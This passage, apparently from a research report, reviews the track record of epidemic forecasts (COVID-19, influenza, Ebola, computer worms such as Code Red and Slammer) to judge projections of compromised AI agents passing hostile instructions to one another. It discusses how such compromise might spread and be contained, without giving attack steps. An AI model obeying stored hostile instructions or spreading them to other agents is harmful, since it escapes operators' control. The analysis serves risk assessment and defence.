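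This pattern can reverse when forecasters compare influenza models with the average of past seasons, which doesn't become less accurate for forecasts further ahead. ContagionLive's *Flu Forecasting Models Consistently More Accurate Than Historical Baseline Models* describes an evaluation in which fewer models consistently beat that average at three and four weeks ahead than at one and two. For West Nile virus in the United States, a historical average beat most models and their ensemble, according to *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*.

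Forecasters keep their forecasts short because of this loss of accuracy. The Imperial researchers stopped at four weeks because they found the errors beyond that unacceptably high. The state forecasts in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* covered only the current week and the next two.

### Why forecasters miss turning points

Most models estimate an epidemic's current growth rate and assume it will stay about the same. Suppose there are 1,000 cases this week and cases are growing by 30% a week. Such a model forecasts 2,856 cases in four weeks. If cases instead grow for one more week and then fall by 20% a week, there will be 666. The model's forecast is exactly right for the first week, but by the fourth it is more than four times the actual number. The baseline forecast of 1,000, which assumes no change, is only 50% too high.

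The US results show this pattern. Death forecasts tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. Models most often predicted an increase in cases for weeks that turned out to be peaks.

Delays make the problem worse. The Imperial models relied mainly on deaths, which lag infections by about 19 days, so R could fall below 1 that long before the death counts reflected it. Changes in behaviour and new variants can also reverse an epidemic's trend with little warning in the case counts. In early 2021, fairly stable restrictions in Germany and Poland made forecasting easier, but *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that models still predicted the rebound caused by the Alpha variant poorly.

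The date of a peak is especially hard to predict. For the seven international models, the median error was 8 days when the forecast came one to two weeks before the peak, and 29 days when it came eight weeks before. At six weeks, the median error ranged from 15 to 34 days across models. The models tended to predict peaks about a week too early. Friedman and colleagues found that the median error fell only slightly after the first wave, from 19 to 16 days.

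Even the direction of an epidemic was hard to forecast. The Imperial researchers sorted each week into one of six phases, such as "likely growing" or "definitely decreasing". Their four-week forecasts matched the phase they later estimated only 29% of the time. But most mismatches were between neighbouring or uncertain phases. Across all forecast horizons, only about 15% of mismatches confused growth with decline.

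Turning points matter most, but grading forecasters only on them would reward anyone who predicts a sudden change every week, because the false alarms wouldn't count. Grading forecasters only after an outbreak among AI agents would likewise reward anyone who constantly warned of one.

### Why ensembles beat most single models

An ensemble forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts, taken separately for each point of the predicted range. If three models forecast 80, 110 and 400 deaths, the median is 110 and the mean is 197, so the median is much closer if 100 people die. The European hub switched from the mean to the median in July 2021 because a few wild forecasts had made its intervals extremely wide.

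Ensembles also gain from errors that cancel out. If n models have no overall bias and each has a typical error of σ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ten models and a typical error of 20, the average is off by about 6 if the errors are independent, but by about 15 if the correlation is 0.5. When every model assumes that the current trend will continue, they all miss the same turning point and combining them helps much less. Ten projections for AI agents that all assumed even mixing and took p from the same trials would have this weakness too.

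The main benefit of an ensemble is consistency. The US ensemble was in the better half of models for more than 75% of its death forecasts, more often than any other model, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. But it was also the least likely to have the single best forecast. In late 2020, however, an ensemble for Germany and Poland did not clearly beat the best single models, according to *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*.

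Giving more weight to models that have recently done well produces only small and unreliable gains in accuracy. Frutos and colleagues found that in every influenza season at least one weighted ensemble beat the unweighted one, but it wasn't always the same one, so a forecaster who has to choose the weighting before the season can't count on that gain.

### Whether mechanistic models do better

Mechanistic models, such as SIR, describe how an infection passes from one member of a population to another. Statistical models fit patterns in the data without describing transmission. If knowing the mechanism greatly improved forecasts, mechanistic models should regularly be more accurate than statistical ones.

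Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, compared model types over ten influenza seasons between 2014 and 2025 and found that no type consistently performed best. Up to 2020, teams forecast visits for influenza-like illness, and statistical models generally did better than mechanistic ones. In the later seasons, teams forecast hospital admissions, and neither type was consistently better. A newer machine-learning model, described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, ranked about ninth of 17 in 2022–23 and was among the top models two seasons later.

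Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) draw a harsher conclusion about SIR models in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They examined a University of Texas model that informed policy in the Austin area, an elaborate variant of SIR that used mobile phone data to track changes in contact. They compared its forecasts of hospital patients, intensive-care patients and deaths up to 20 days ahead with the actual numbers from August 2020 to April 2022.

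The model forecast too many hospital and intensive-care patients, especially at longer range and when numbers were rising. The bias was weaker for deaths. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute the bias to assumptions such as even mixing and a closed population, and say their conclusions apply to all models built from the same kind of differential equations.

The study evaluated one model in one metropolitan area and did not compare it with a baseline, so its results don't show whether a forecast of no change would have been better. It also did not test which assumption caused the errors. The national death forecasts were mostly too low during rises, so the equations do not always overpredict.

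Models based on SIR also ended up at opposite ends of the US ranking of death forecasts. UMass-MechBayes had a relative WIS of 0.63, almost as good as the ensemble, while UCLA-SuEIR scored 1.37. How a team estimates the rates and expresses its uncertainty seems to matter more than whether it uses SIR equations.

An SIR model is therefore a reasonable starting point for AI agents, but its description of the mechanism is no reason to trust it more than a simple extrapolation. Unlike an extrapolation, a mechanistic model can estimate what would happen if operators changed c or g, but forecast scores don't measure how accurate those estimates are.

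### What these forecasts depend on

All of these forecasts rely on regular counts. Health agencies reported COVID-19 cases and deaths throughout the pandemic, so forecasters could update their models every week, although the agencies often revised the numbers. There seems to be no comparable public count of compromised agents, and adding up the reports from studies would not produce one because the studies don't agree on what a case is. Death forecasts were more accurate partly because they could also use an earlier signal. For agents, that signal could be the number that have stored a hostile instruction but not yet acted on it, if operators could count them.

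Forecasters also need to know how long one case takes to lead to the next (the generation time) and how long cases take to show up in the data. The Imperial researchers assumed the same delays in every country, and their forecasts were still useful one week ahead. For agents, this information is incomplete. In Palisade's laboratory chain, each hop took about 54 minutes on average, but the OpenClaw projection gives no length for its cycles.

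Influenza forecasters can also draw on many past seasons, whereas there is no comparable series of past outbreaks among AI agents. *Game Over for the Baseline*, for example, uses weekly US hospitalisation rates going back to 2009. Forecasting experience seems to help too. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in the challenge tended to be more accurate, although the link was statistically significant in only four seasons.

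COVID-19 had no past seasons either, yet most models still beat the baseline on deaths, so a long history helps but isn't essential. Counts and known delays matter more, and a first outbreak among AI agents might offer neither. The closest comparison is probably the US forecasts of COVID-19 cases, which had no early signal and mostly did worse than the baseline. Even those forecasters had weekly counts and a fair idea of the generation time.

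The speed at which AI agents could spread makes the comparison even less favourable. Early COVID-19 had a generation time of about five days, so a four-week forecast covered five or six generations. At 54 minutes per hop, agents would go through that many in about five hours. Palisade's twelve-hour projection covers about 16 rounds of copying, equivalent to roughly eleven weeks of COVID-19 and far beyond the point where the Imperial researchers stopped forecasting.

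Counting generations may exaggerate the difficulty, however. Epidemic forecasts fail partly because people's behaviour and the virus change over several weeks. If operators notice nothing for twelve hours, conditions could stay more stable over 16 generations of agents than over 16 generations of a virus. Errors in the growth factor would still compound, and an estimate 10% too high would make the projection 4.6 times the correct figure after 16 generations.

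## How long-range epidemic projections have turned out

The projections for AI agents run until most of a population is compromised, and they hold only if operators do not change their behavior. Their closest counterparts in epidemiology are projections that run for months under stated conditions, rather than weekly forecasts. Such a projection can miss because the model is wrong or because the conditions did not hold, so each one has to be judged in light of its stated conditions.

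### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014, with Ebola spreading out of control in West Africa, the CDC projected 550,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or about 1.4 million including unreported ones (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*). The projection assumed no additional interventions and no change in community behaviour, such as safer burials. The whole epidemic, which also affected Guinea and continued after that January, ended with 28,610 reported cases (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017, *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*).

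The projection of 550,000 reported cases was 19 times the 28,610 that were actually reported. People often compare the 28,610 with the projection of 1.4 million instead, but that projection includes unreported cases.

To correct for under-reporting, the CDC team calculated how many hospital beds Ebola patients should have occupied on 28 August and compared this with experts' estimates of the number in use. The gap implied about 2.5 real cases for every reported one. The team derived this factor from Liberian data for that date alone and applied it to both countries through January. Meltzer and colleagues warned that the factor could change over time, and that full treatment units might be turning away patients, who would then be missing from the bed counts.

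Compounding contributed far more to the total than the correction did. The model put reported cases at about 8,000 on 30 September, and growth to 550,000 over the next 112 days takes about six doublings. Meltzer and colleagues had checked the model against newly reported cases and found it 9% too high for Liberia after 11 days and 7% too low for Sierra Leone after 16. Since cases were doubling about every 20 days, that check covered less than one doubling. They suggested that about three months might be a more appropriate limit for such projections, but the January figure reached almost five months beyond their data.

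Local growth was also slower than exponential. Chowell and colleagues found that outbreaks within districts levelled off after a few generations. These outbreaks started at different times, and their combined growth looked exponential. District data became public only in November 2014, after the main surge, so most modellers had worked from national totals.

Exponential and quadratic growth are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose two outbreaks both grow from 100 cases to 400 in 40 days. In the first, cases double every 20 days. In the second, the square root of the number of cases rises steadily, from 10 to 20. On day 20 they have 200 and 225 cases. If both patterns continue, by day 180 the first has 51,200 cases and the second about 3,000.

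Ebola spreads through close contact, and more than 70% of transmission could occur within families and extended families, so each infected person soon ran out of new people to infect. People also became more careful. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale response. The later aid therefore cannot explain the whole gap between the projection and the outcome.

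*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reviewed 22 models that assumed no further response to the epidemic, and 18 of them forecast too many cases. The average percentage error grew by 29% with each additional week ahead, or about 13-fold over ten weeks. Models that restrained growth in some way, for example with a transmission rate that declined over time, had errors about 90% lower. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, written during the epidemic, already used such a model, which let rates of hospitalisation and safe burial change.

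The CDC defended its projection as "a warning and a call to action", Medical News Today reported. A later review by Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues, *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, describes the initial estimates as a worst case that other countries acted to prevent. By March 2015, ten countries had given about $2.2 billion in aid. Chowell and colleagues think the dire early estimates probably helped bring about the response.

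The same CDC paper also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were effectively isolated by late December. The later review quotes an assessment that this closely matched events. This is better evidence for the model than the 1.4 million projection, because its conditions were closer to what happened. But the result depended heavily on how isolation reached 70%. In a version with a slower start and the same December target, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day, a rate that would produce the epidemic's entire recorded total in three weeks.

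### A test with simulated outbreaks

Nobody can rerun the Ebola epidemic without the aid it received, so a US research programme called RAPIDD tested forecasters on simulated outbreaks. Eight teams forecast four outbreaks generated by a detailed model of Liberia (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018, *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge*). The teams received imperfect data on five dates and did not know in advance how strong the control measures would be.

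At the first date, the teams' estimates of final outbreak size were off by 260% to 800%. By the second date, just before the peak, they were within 10% to 20%. Early estimates of R ranged from 1.0 to 2.7, although the organisers had set it between 1.5 and 1.6 in every outbreak. In a well-mixed SIR model, an R of 1.0 produces no outbreak, while an R of 2.7 produces one that infects 92% of the population.

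In the fourth outbreak, the control measures failed and cases kept rising. Noise in the reports produced a brief dip, which most models treated as a real decline. Every model underestimated the final size, so long-range projections are not always too high. Even the model that had generated the outbreak failed to predict the renewed rise when researchers fitted it to the noisy data.

More complex models were not more accurate. Two of the three best models for forecasting weekly cases had only two parameters, but so did the worst. The organisers also asked policymakers what they most wanted to know. An early forecast of an outbreak's total size would have been among the most useful, but it was also among the hardest to get right.

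### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, probably the best-known projection of the COVID-19 pandemic. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything to slow the virus. Britain went into lockdown a week later, so that condition did not hold. It was unlikely to hold even without a lockdown, because people change their behaviour when they see others dying.

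The assumptions behind the projected death toll are easier to check than the toll itself. Report 9 used an R0 of 2.4, projected that 81% of the population would be infected, and assumed that about 0.9% of infections would be fatal. Multiplying 81% of 65 million people by 0.9% gives about 470,000 deaths, so the projected toll follows almost entirely from the infection share and the fatality rate. Antibody surveys in England after the first wave pointed to a similar fatality rate. The 81% remains untested because no large country let the original virus spread unchecked.

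Report 9 also projected deaths under policies closer to those Britain adopted. With strict distancing and school closures switched on and off according to intensive-care admissions, it projected thousands or tens of thousands of deaths over two years. Britain recorded more than 150,000, so the projection was too low. This is only a loose test, because the government did not follow those rules and new variants and vaccines arrived.

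### Scenarios for COVID-19 in the United States

In each round of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, several teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks under four scenarios. The scenarios usually combined two levels of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined the 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022.

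They first compared the scenarios with what happened. The scenarios varied 28 factors, 19 of which could be checked against later data. For 14 of those 19 factors, the true value fell between the two assumed levels. Variants that no scenario had anticipated disrupted seven of the 14 rounds of projections, on average 22 weeks in.

To test the models separately, Howerton and colleagues then looked only at the 31% of scenarios and weeks that had come closest to reality. The table shows how the hub's ensemble did, with errors measured by the weighted interval score.

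| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to a no-change baseline | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |
| Ensemble's 95% coverage | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Typical single model's 95% coverage | 40% | 42% | 42% |

Projections made months ahead were more accurate than a no-change baseline when their assumptions roughly held. They were less accurate than the four-week forecasts, which could use newer data. The 95% intervals from single models missed the actual outcome more than half the time, and all four projections for AI agents come from single models.

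The ensemble still had trouble predicting turning points. It correctly identified the trend (rising, flat or falling) 43% of the time, compared with 34% for assuming that the current trend would continue, but it identified only 24% of the increases. Correct assumptions also did not guarantee a good projection. The range of transmissibility assumed for the Delta variant included the true value, yet those projections were the worst of any period. The projections were very good for the first Omicron wave, when modellers had early data from South Africa.

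These scores somewhat overstate the hub's accuracy, because Howerton and colleagues chose the closest scenarios with hindsight. A health department reading four projections in advance could not know which one to use. In 43% of comparisons, the best projections did not come from the scenarios closest to reality, so some projections must have been more accurate despite less realistic assumptions.

### Policy scenarios in France

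In France, two modelling teams, most often the one at the Pasteur Institute, gave the government scenarios for the coming weeks and months. Ten of their national reports from late 2020 to 2022 can be compared fairly with hospital data once every scenario whose assumptions about lockdowns, variants or vaccination turned out to be false is removed. This is a harsher test, because errors in the remaining scenarios cannot be excused by saying that a projection led to a policy that prevented it.

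Hospital numbers stayed below the best case in six of the ten reports, fell between the best and worst cases in three, and exceeded the worst case in one. In three periods the modellers published an update within about a month. Each update was more optimistic than the original report, and these three updates were the only reports whose range contained the actual outcome.

After a month, the middle scenario was typically off by about a third of the highest level France had reached during the pandemic. For intensive care, the worst case was off by nearly 6,000 beds, compared with a peak of about 7,000 occupied beds.

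The best-case scenarios were the most accurate, but often because the range of scenarios was so wide. One report from July 2021 had more than 100 scenarios, with projected peaks from about 1,000 to 4,000 hospital admissions a day, and the actual peak was about half the lowest projection. Eight scenarios proved fairly accurate at two to four weeks, but only three of them came from a report with a fairly narrow range. At six to eight weeks, four scenarios proved fairly accurate, and only one came from such a report.

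This record covers one country and mostly one team, so it does not show that such models overestimate everywhere. It is also unclear whether the equations exaggerated spread or the modellers were too pessimistic about how well restrictions worked. In *Early Forecasts of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Pathak and Williams (2022) found signs that, in the first US wave, two mechanistic models of the SIR type did better than two statistical models over longer periods and worse over shorter ones, but four models are too few to settle which type is better at long range.

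### Why early data cannot fix the peak

Better data would not have removed all of these errors. In the model that Castro and colleagues fitted to Spain, susceptible people enter confinement at a rate a per day and leave it at a rate b. While infections are still rare, the share of people still circulating after t days is

s = [b + a × exp(−(a + b)t)] / (a + b)

and active cases grow at a daily rate of βs − γ. Growth stops only if s falls below γ/β. With the values Castro and colleagues obtained for Spain, a β of 0.425 and a γ of 0.021, that threshold is 4.9%.

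The table below compares two versions of this model, both starting from 100 active cases. In version A, a is 0.062 and b is 0.007, again as in Spain. In version B, a is 0.059 and b is zero, so nobody leaves confinement.

| Day | Active cases, version A | Active cases, version B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 746 | 755 |
| 12 | 2,940 | 3,000 |
| 18 | 7,630 | 7,630 |
| 30 | 24,500 | 21,000 |
| 60 | 87,400 | 30,900 |
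| 120 | 359,000 | 10,700 |

For the first 18 days the two curves stay within about 2% of each other, and no real case count is that precise. On day 18, 36% of people are still circulating in version A and 35% in version B. The circulating share eventually levels off at 10% in version A, which is too high to stop the spread. In version B it falls below 4.9% on day 51, and cases peak. The outcome depends on how many people leave confinement, and that number hardly affects the early data.

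Both curves bend downwards during those 18 days, so Castro and colleagues warn that slowing growth does not mean an epidemic is coming under control. An operator who disconnects agents during an outbreak would face the same problem if a few of them kept being reconnected.

Long-range projections become more reliable around an epidemic's peak, but they can still be imprecise. Even when Castro and colleagues added data from three weeks after Spain's peak, their estimates of when cases would fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

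Chance limits the precision of a forecast even when the modeller knows every rate exactly. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers outbreaks that are bound to die out because R0 is below 1. When R0 is above about 0.41, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than the mean. With an R0 of 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one case reaches an average of five cases, including the first, with a standard deviation of about 13.

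### How far ahead outbreaks are predictable

In *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* (2017), Scarpino and Petri tried to measure predictability without choosing a model. Their method looks at the order of successive case counts. Three weekly counts can be ranked in six ways, such as rising throughout or falling throughout. Predictability is 1 minus the permutation entropy, which measures how evenly these patterns are spread. It is 1 if only one pattern ever occurs and 0 if all six are equally common, because past patterns then don't help predict the next one.

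A stretch of data in which cases only rise has a predictability of 1. If cases rise for half the period and fall for the other half, two patterns are equally common (ignoring the few weeks around the peak), and predictability drops to 1 − log 2/log 6, or 0.61. Longer stretches contain more turning points and so tend to be less predictable.

Scarpino and Petri found in real data that outbreaks become less predictable over longer periods. According to the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), predictability was close to 1 for nine infectious diseases over short periods early in outbreaks. *EpiFlow* (2026), which applies their method to hospital admissions and wastewater, cites earlier work in which predictability fell significantly beyond 10 to 16 weeks.

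The 10 to 16 weeks refer to the length of the data examined, so they are not quite a limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast. The measure is also unaffected by the size of changes in case numbers. Growth of 10% a week and growth of 50% a week both score 1, although a forecaster who confused them would be badly wrong within a month. High predictability early in an outbreak is therefore compatible with the RAPIDD teams' errors of several hundred per cent. The number of weeks also cannot be applied to AI agents, because a generation of spread among them may last an hour.

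### Whether an averted projection can be wrong

Defenders of the Ebola projection and of Report 9 argue that the projected disasters did not happen because people acted to prevent them. The argument is logically sound, because the projections were for what would happen without such action. But it would defend a projection of 14 million Ebola cases just as well as one of 1.4 million, so it gives no reason to believe either figure.

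An inaccurate projection can still be useful as a warning. The Ebola projection was far too high, but it may have saved many lives. However, an inflated projection can also lead officials to misjudge whether restrictions are worth the harm they do. It also inflates later claims of success, because the number of cases a response prevented is usually calculated by subtracting the actual number of cases from the projection.

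Parts of a projection can still be tested when a response averts the outcome it described. Modellers can check growth before the response, which in Guéckédou was already too slow to match the projection. They can also check the same model's projections whose assumed conditions did occur, such as those for France. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the model with the conditions that actually occurred.

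Rerunning a model with the conditions that actually occurred tests it only if someone measured those conditions independently, because a model whose inputs were inferred from the outcome would always fit. In February 2022, French modellers noted that the Omicron wave had followed their scenario in which people reduced their contacts by 20%, but mobility data showed no major change in movement. People may have reduced their contacts in ways that such data miss, or the model may have overestimated the spread.

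A checkable projection therefore needs conditions that others can measure, results both with no response and with several plausible responses, and a range for the early outbreak, before anyone is likely to respond. The OpenClaw projection could meet the last requirement. For the most resistant model, it projects that compromised agents will multiply by 2.85 per cycle, so one case should become about 23 after three cycles. If observers found an average of only five across many separate introductions, the projected rate would be wrong for those agents, whatever their owners did later. Nobody can yet make that comparison because the projection does not specify how long a cycle lasts.

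## How the same models fared against computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help. Worms are the closest precedent for failure spreading among AI agents, because they infect machines and can spread within minutes. Researchers have fitted epidemic curves to several worms, but they began with computer viruses, an older kind of program that spreads when people share an infected disk or file.

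### Viruses on floppy disks

From 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White at IBM applied SIS models to computer viruses. Because people mostly swapped floppy disks with a few colleagues, Kephart and White replaced even mixing with networks in which each machine shared software with only a few others. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) summarises the finding that a virus still needs an R0 above 1 to spread, but that local sharing can slow its growth from exponential to roughly linear.

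Peter Tippett, the president of a software company, expected much faster growth. He predicted that every virus would spread exponentially until it infected about 20% of all computers. Tech Monitor reported his forecast that viruses would affect up to 8 million PCs, directly or indirectly, within two years.

Kephart and White, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, tested exponential growth against incident records from a large, stable group of business PCs. In the first three quarters of 1990, incidents doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate they would have risen 9-fold over the next 15 months, but they rose only 2.5-fold, and a linear forecast would have been closer. Kephart and White extrapolated after the fact, but two industry surveys had published doubling times of 4.3 and 5.2 months, which would have given an 11-fold and a 7-fold rise.

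The records for individual viruses test the two theories better than the total number of incidents, which also grew as people wrote new viruses. Some viruses became more common, others held steady, and one called Brain almost disappeared, a pattern consistent with the IBM model but not with Tippett's.

*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the slow growth to local software exchange. It also suggests that so few machines in well-protected companies had viruses because staff who found an infected machine checked its neighbours too. After the companies in the IBM sample adopted antivirus software, user training and central reporting, the average incident shrank from 3.4 PCs to 1.6. Operators could similarly check every agent that a compromised one had written to.

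Infection counts were also a better guide than news coverage. In early 1992, journalists predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands or millions of PCs on 6 March. White and colleagues already knew from their records that the virus was uncommon, and in most places it was hard to find a verified case of lost data afterwards.

### Code Red and the logistic curve

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, according to Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*. It stopped spreading at midnight UTC because of a cutoff in its own code. Hours later, Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, a message to a security mailing list, proposed a model of the outbreak. It is the SIR model without recovery:

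da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start. The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve,

a = 1 / [1 + exp(−K(t − T))]

where T is the time at which half the vulnerable machines are infected.

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted this curve to the worm's probes (attempts to reach new machines) recorded at one site. They obtained a K of 1.8, a T of 11.9 and a maximum of 510,000 probes per hour. The table shows their curve plus a constant 13,500 probes per hour, roughly the level before the outbreak.

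| Hour of the day | Probes recorded | Logistic curve plus background |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36,600 | 29,700 |
| 11 | 116,100 | 97,800 |
| 12 | 295,300 | 291,400 |
| 13 | 466,500 | 461,600 |
| 14 | 521,000 | 512,100 |
| 15 | 513,500 | 521,600 |

The match is close, but the researchers chose the three values after seeing the whole outbreak. Such a fit shows that the curve has the right shape, but not that anyone could have predicted it at 10 o'clock.

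The model did lead to one conclusion that others could check. An earlier version of Code Red had been circulating for days, but a programming error made all its copies try the same addresses in the same order. New copies mostly repeated what the first had done, so the worm spread slowly and linearly. Staniford inferred from the explosive growth on 19 July that someone had released a corrected version that morning, and analysis of the code later confirmed this.

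The corrected version came very close to even mixing. Each copy picked addresses at random from the whole internet, so every vulnerable machine not shielded by a firewall was equally likely to be infected next. A modeller therefore did not need to know which machines normally communicated with one another.

Other worms soon broke this pattern. Code Red II, an unrelated worm released that August, chose seven out of eight targets from addresses close to its own. Staniford and colleagues considered it much harder to model because its spread depends on the clustering of vulnerable machines. Nimda, which appeared in September, used at least five routes, including email and shared folders, and spread widely behind firewalls.

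### Adding patching and congestion

The logistic curve never falls, because in that model an infected machine stays infected. But the number of machines sending out probes fell during the last hours of 19 July. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explain the decline with a two-factor model. The first factor is that people cleaned, patched and disconnected machines. The second is that the worm's own traffic overloaded some routers and slowed its spread. Written in shares of all vulnerable machines, the model is

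di/dt = β₀ (1 − i)^η s i − γ i

dr/dt = γ i

dq/dt = μ s (i + r)

where i is the share currently infected, r the share removed after infection, q the share patched before infection, and s the share still susceptible. Patching speeds up as more machines have been infected, which is a form of behavioural feedback. The exponent η sets how strongly congestion slows the worm.

The two-factor model reproduces the late decline. It has only about 60% of vulnerable machines infected at 19:00 UTC, while the plain model has nearly all of them infected. Both models fit the early growth, and nobody had an independent count of the vulnerable machines online that day.

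There is good evidence for the first factor, since more than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had stopped probing before the midnight cutoff. The evidence for congestion is weaker, although the model relies on it heavily. With the values Zou and colleagues chose, about 39% of machines are infected at the peak, only about 14% have been patched before infection, and congestion has cut the transmission rate to 22% of its starting value. They cite reports of failing routers, but no measurement of a slowdown on that scale.

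Such a slowdown would also reduce the number of infected machines that monitors detect. An infected machine sending 11 probes per second, the typical rate for Code Red, has a 45% chance per hour of reaching a monitor that covers 65,536 addresses. At 22% of that speed, the chance is 12%. A drop in the number of machines detected could therefore result from slower probing, but in the comparison with the model it is interpreted as fewer infections.

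Zou and colleagues conclude that traditional epidemic models always overestimate a worm's spread. They chose the values in their own model to match the data, so it was not a forecast. They say that predicting a future worm would require a way to determine those values beforehand.

### A prediction made during an outbreak

Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001, and this time Staniford made a real prediction. At 10:00 in California (17:00 UTC), he replied to a message on the same mailing list that gave hourly counts from one site, the latest of which was five or six hours old. He estimated K at 0.75 and predicted that the worm would run out of new machines early that afternoon. He also estimated that there were about 45% as many vulnerable machines as in July. With random probing, K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so a fall in K to less than half its July value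 suggested a similar fall in the number of targets.

That evening, Staniford (2001) reported in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* that the worm had "pretty much saturated". Independent data in a case study also called *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002), support the timing. They found that new infections peaked between 14:00 and 16:00 UTC and that the worm approached saturation after 17:00. The prediction was right to within a few hours, although Staniford posted it after the peak had passed.

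The predicted size looks less accurate. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by midnight, which is 77% of the July figure rather than 45%. They also surveyed machines infected in July and found that only 32% had been patched before the second outbreak, which would leave 68% vulnerable.

The count of 275,000 infected machines may be too high, since a machine that changes its address appears twice. A logistic curve grows fastest at the halfway point, where it adds K/4 of the total per hour. With a total of 275,000 and a K of 0.7, the value Staniford settled on that evening, the peak would be about 48,000 machines per hour. The actual peak was just under 30,000, which would fit a total of about 170,000. Either the count includes many duplicates, or no single logistic curve describes the outbreak.

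### Slammer

On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, spread about a hundred times as fast as Code Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

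The logistic curve fitted the worm's early spread extremely well, but then the number of probes abruptly levelled off. Each copy sent probes as fast as its connection allowed, so the copies were soon competing for the same bandwidth, and some networks failed under the load. If the worm had kept following the curve, it would have reached 90% of 75,000 machines in less than three minutes.

People had almost nothing to do with this slowdown. Many sites began to filter the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Adding behavioural feedback would not have improved on the plain curve, which lacked a limit on how much traffic the network could carry.

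A modeller can in principle calculate K for a randomly probing worm before an outbreak, by multiplying the number of addresses that one copy tries per unit of time by the share of addresses that are vulnerable. Slammer's copies averaged about 4,000 probes per second, and there are about 4.3 billion addresses. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, K is about 4 per minute, compared with the 7 that Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated from the data. For Code Red, 11 probes per second and 359,000 vulnerable machines give a K of 3.3 per hour, compared with a fitted value of 1.8.

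Both results are within a factor of two, which is impressive for a calculation that used no data on how the outbreaks grew. A factor of two is still a large error for a forecast, because halving K doubles the time to saturation. The published estimates are not exact either. In the logistic model, a K of 7 per minute means doubling every 5.9 seconds, not every 8.5.

The year before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues warned that a worm could infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour. Slammer showed that this was possible. But they did not predict when such a worm would appear or how many machines it would infect, so their warning was not a forecast of an outbreak.

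### Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya

Conficker shows how much a worm's spread can depend on facts that are missing from an early infection curve. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used, and still infected millions of machines. Later versions also spread through USB drives and shared folders. The worm's reach depended on who had installed the patch, and patching is rarely even. Moore and colleagues found that by 14 August 2001, almost four weeks after the first Code Red outbreak, owners had patched 66% of the surveyed machines in the United Kingdom but only 13% in China.

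Halstead and Righetti (2026) recount in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that WannaCry stopped after seven hours in May 2017 because its code contained an accidental kill switch. A curve fitted in the sixth hour would not have predicted this. Similarly, only someone who had read Code Red's code could have predicted its midnight cutoff.

NotPetya followed in June 2017. The attackers distributed it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it then spread through the internal networks of companies that installed the update. Many of the first victims therefore received it from one source at about the same time, which is closer to a common-cause failure than to contagion. An R0 fitted to that part of the outbreak would have partly measured how many customers the software had. The attackers designed the worm to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm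 worldwide. Staniford's model of Code Red left out internal networks, which carried much of NotPetya's spread.

### Estimating the damage from AI-enabled worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, ask how much more damage worms would do if AI helped people write them. Their report does not cover worms that infect AI agents. They break the risk down into how many people could launch a destructive worm, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do. They do not simulate an outbreak.

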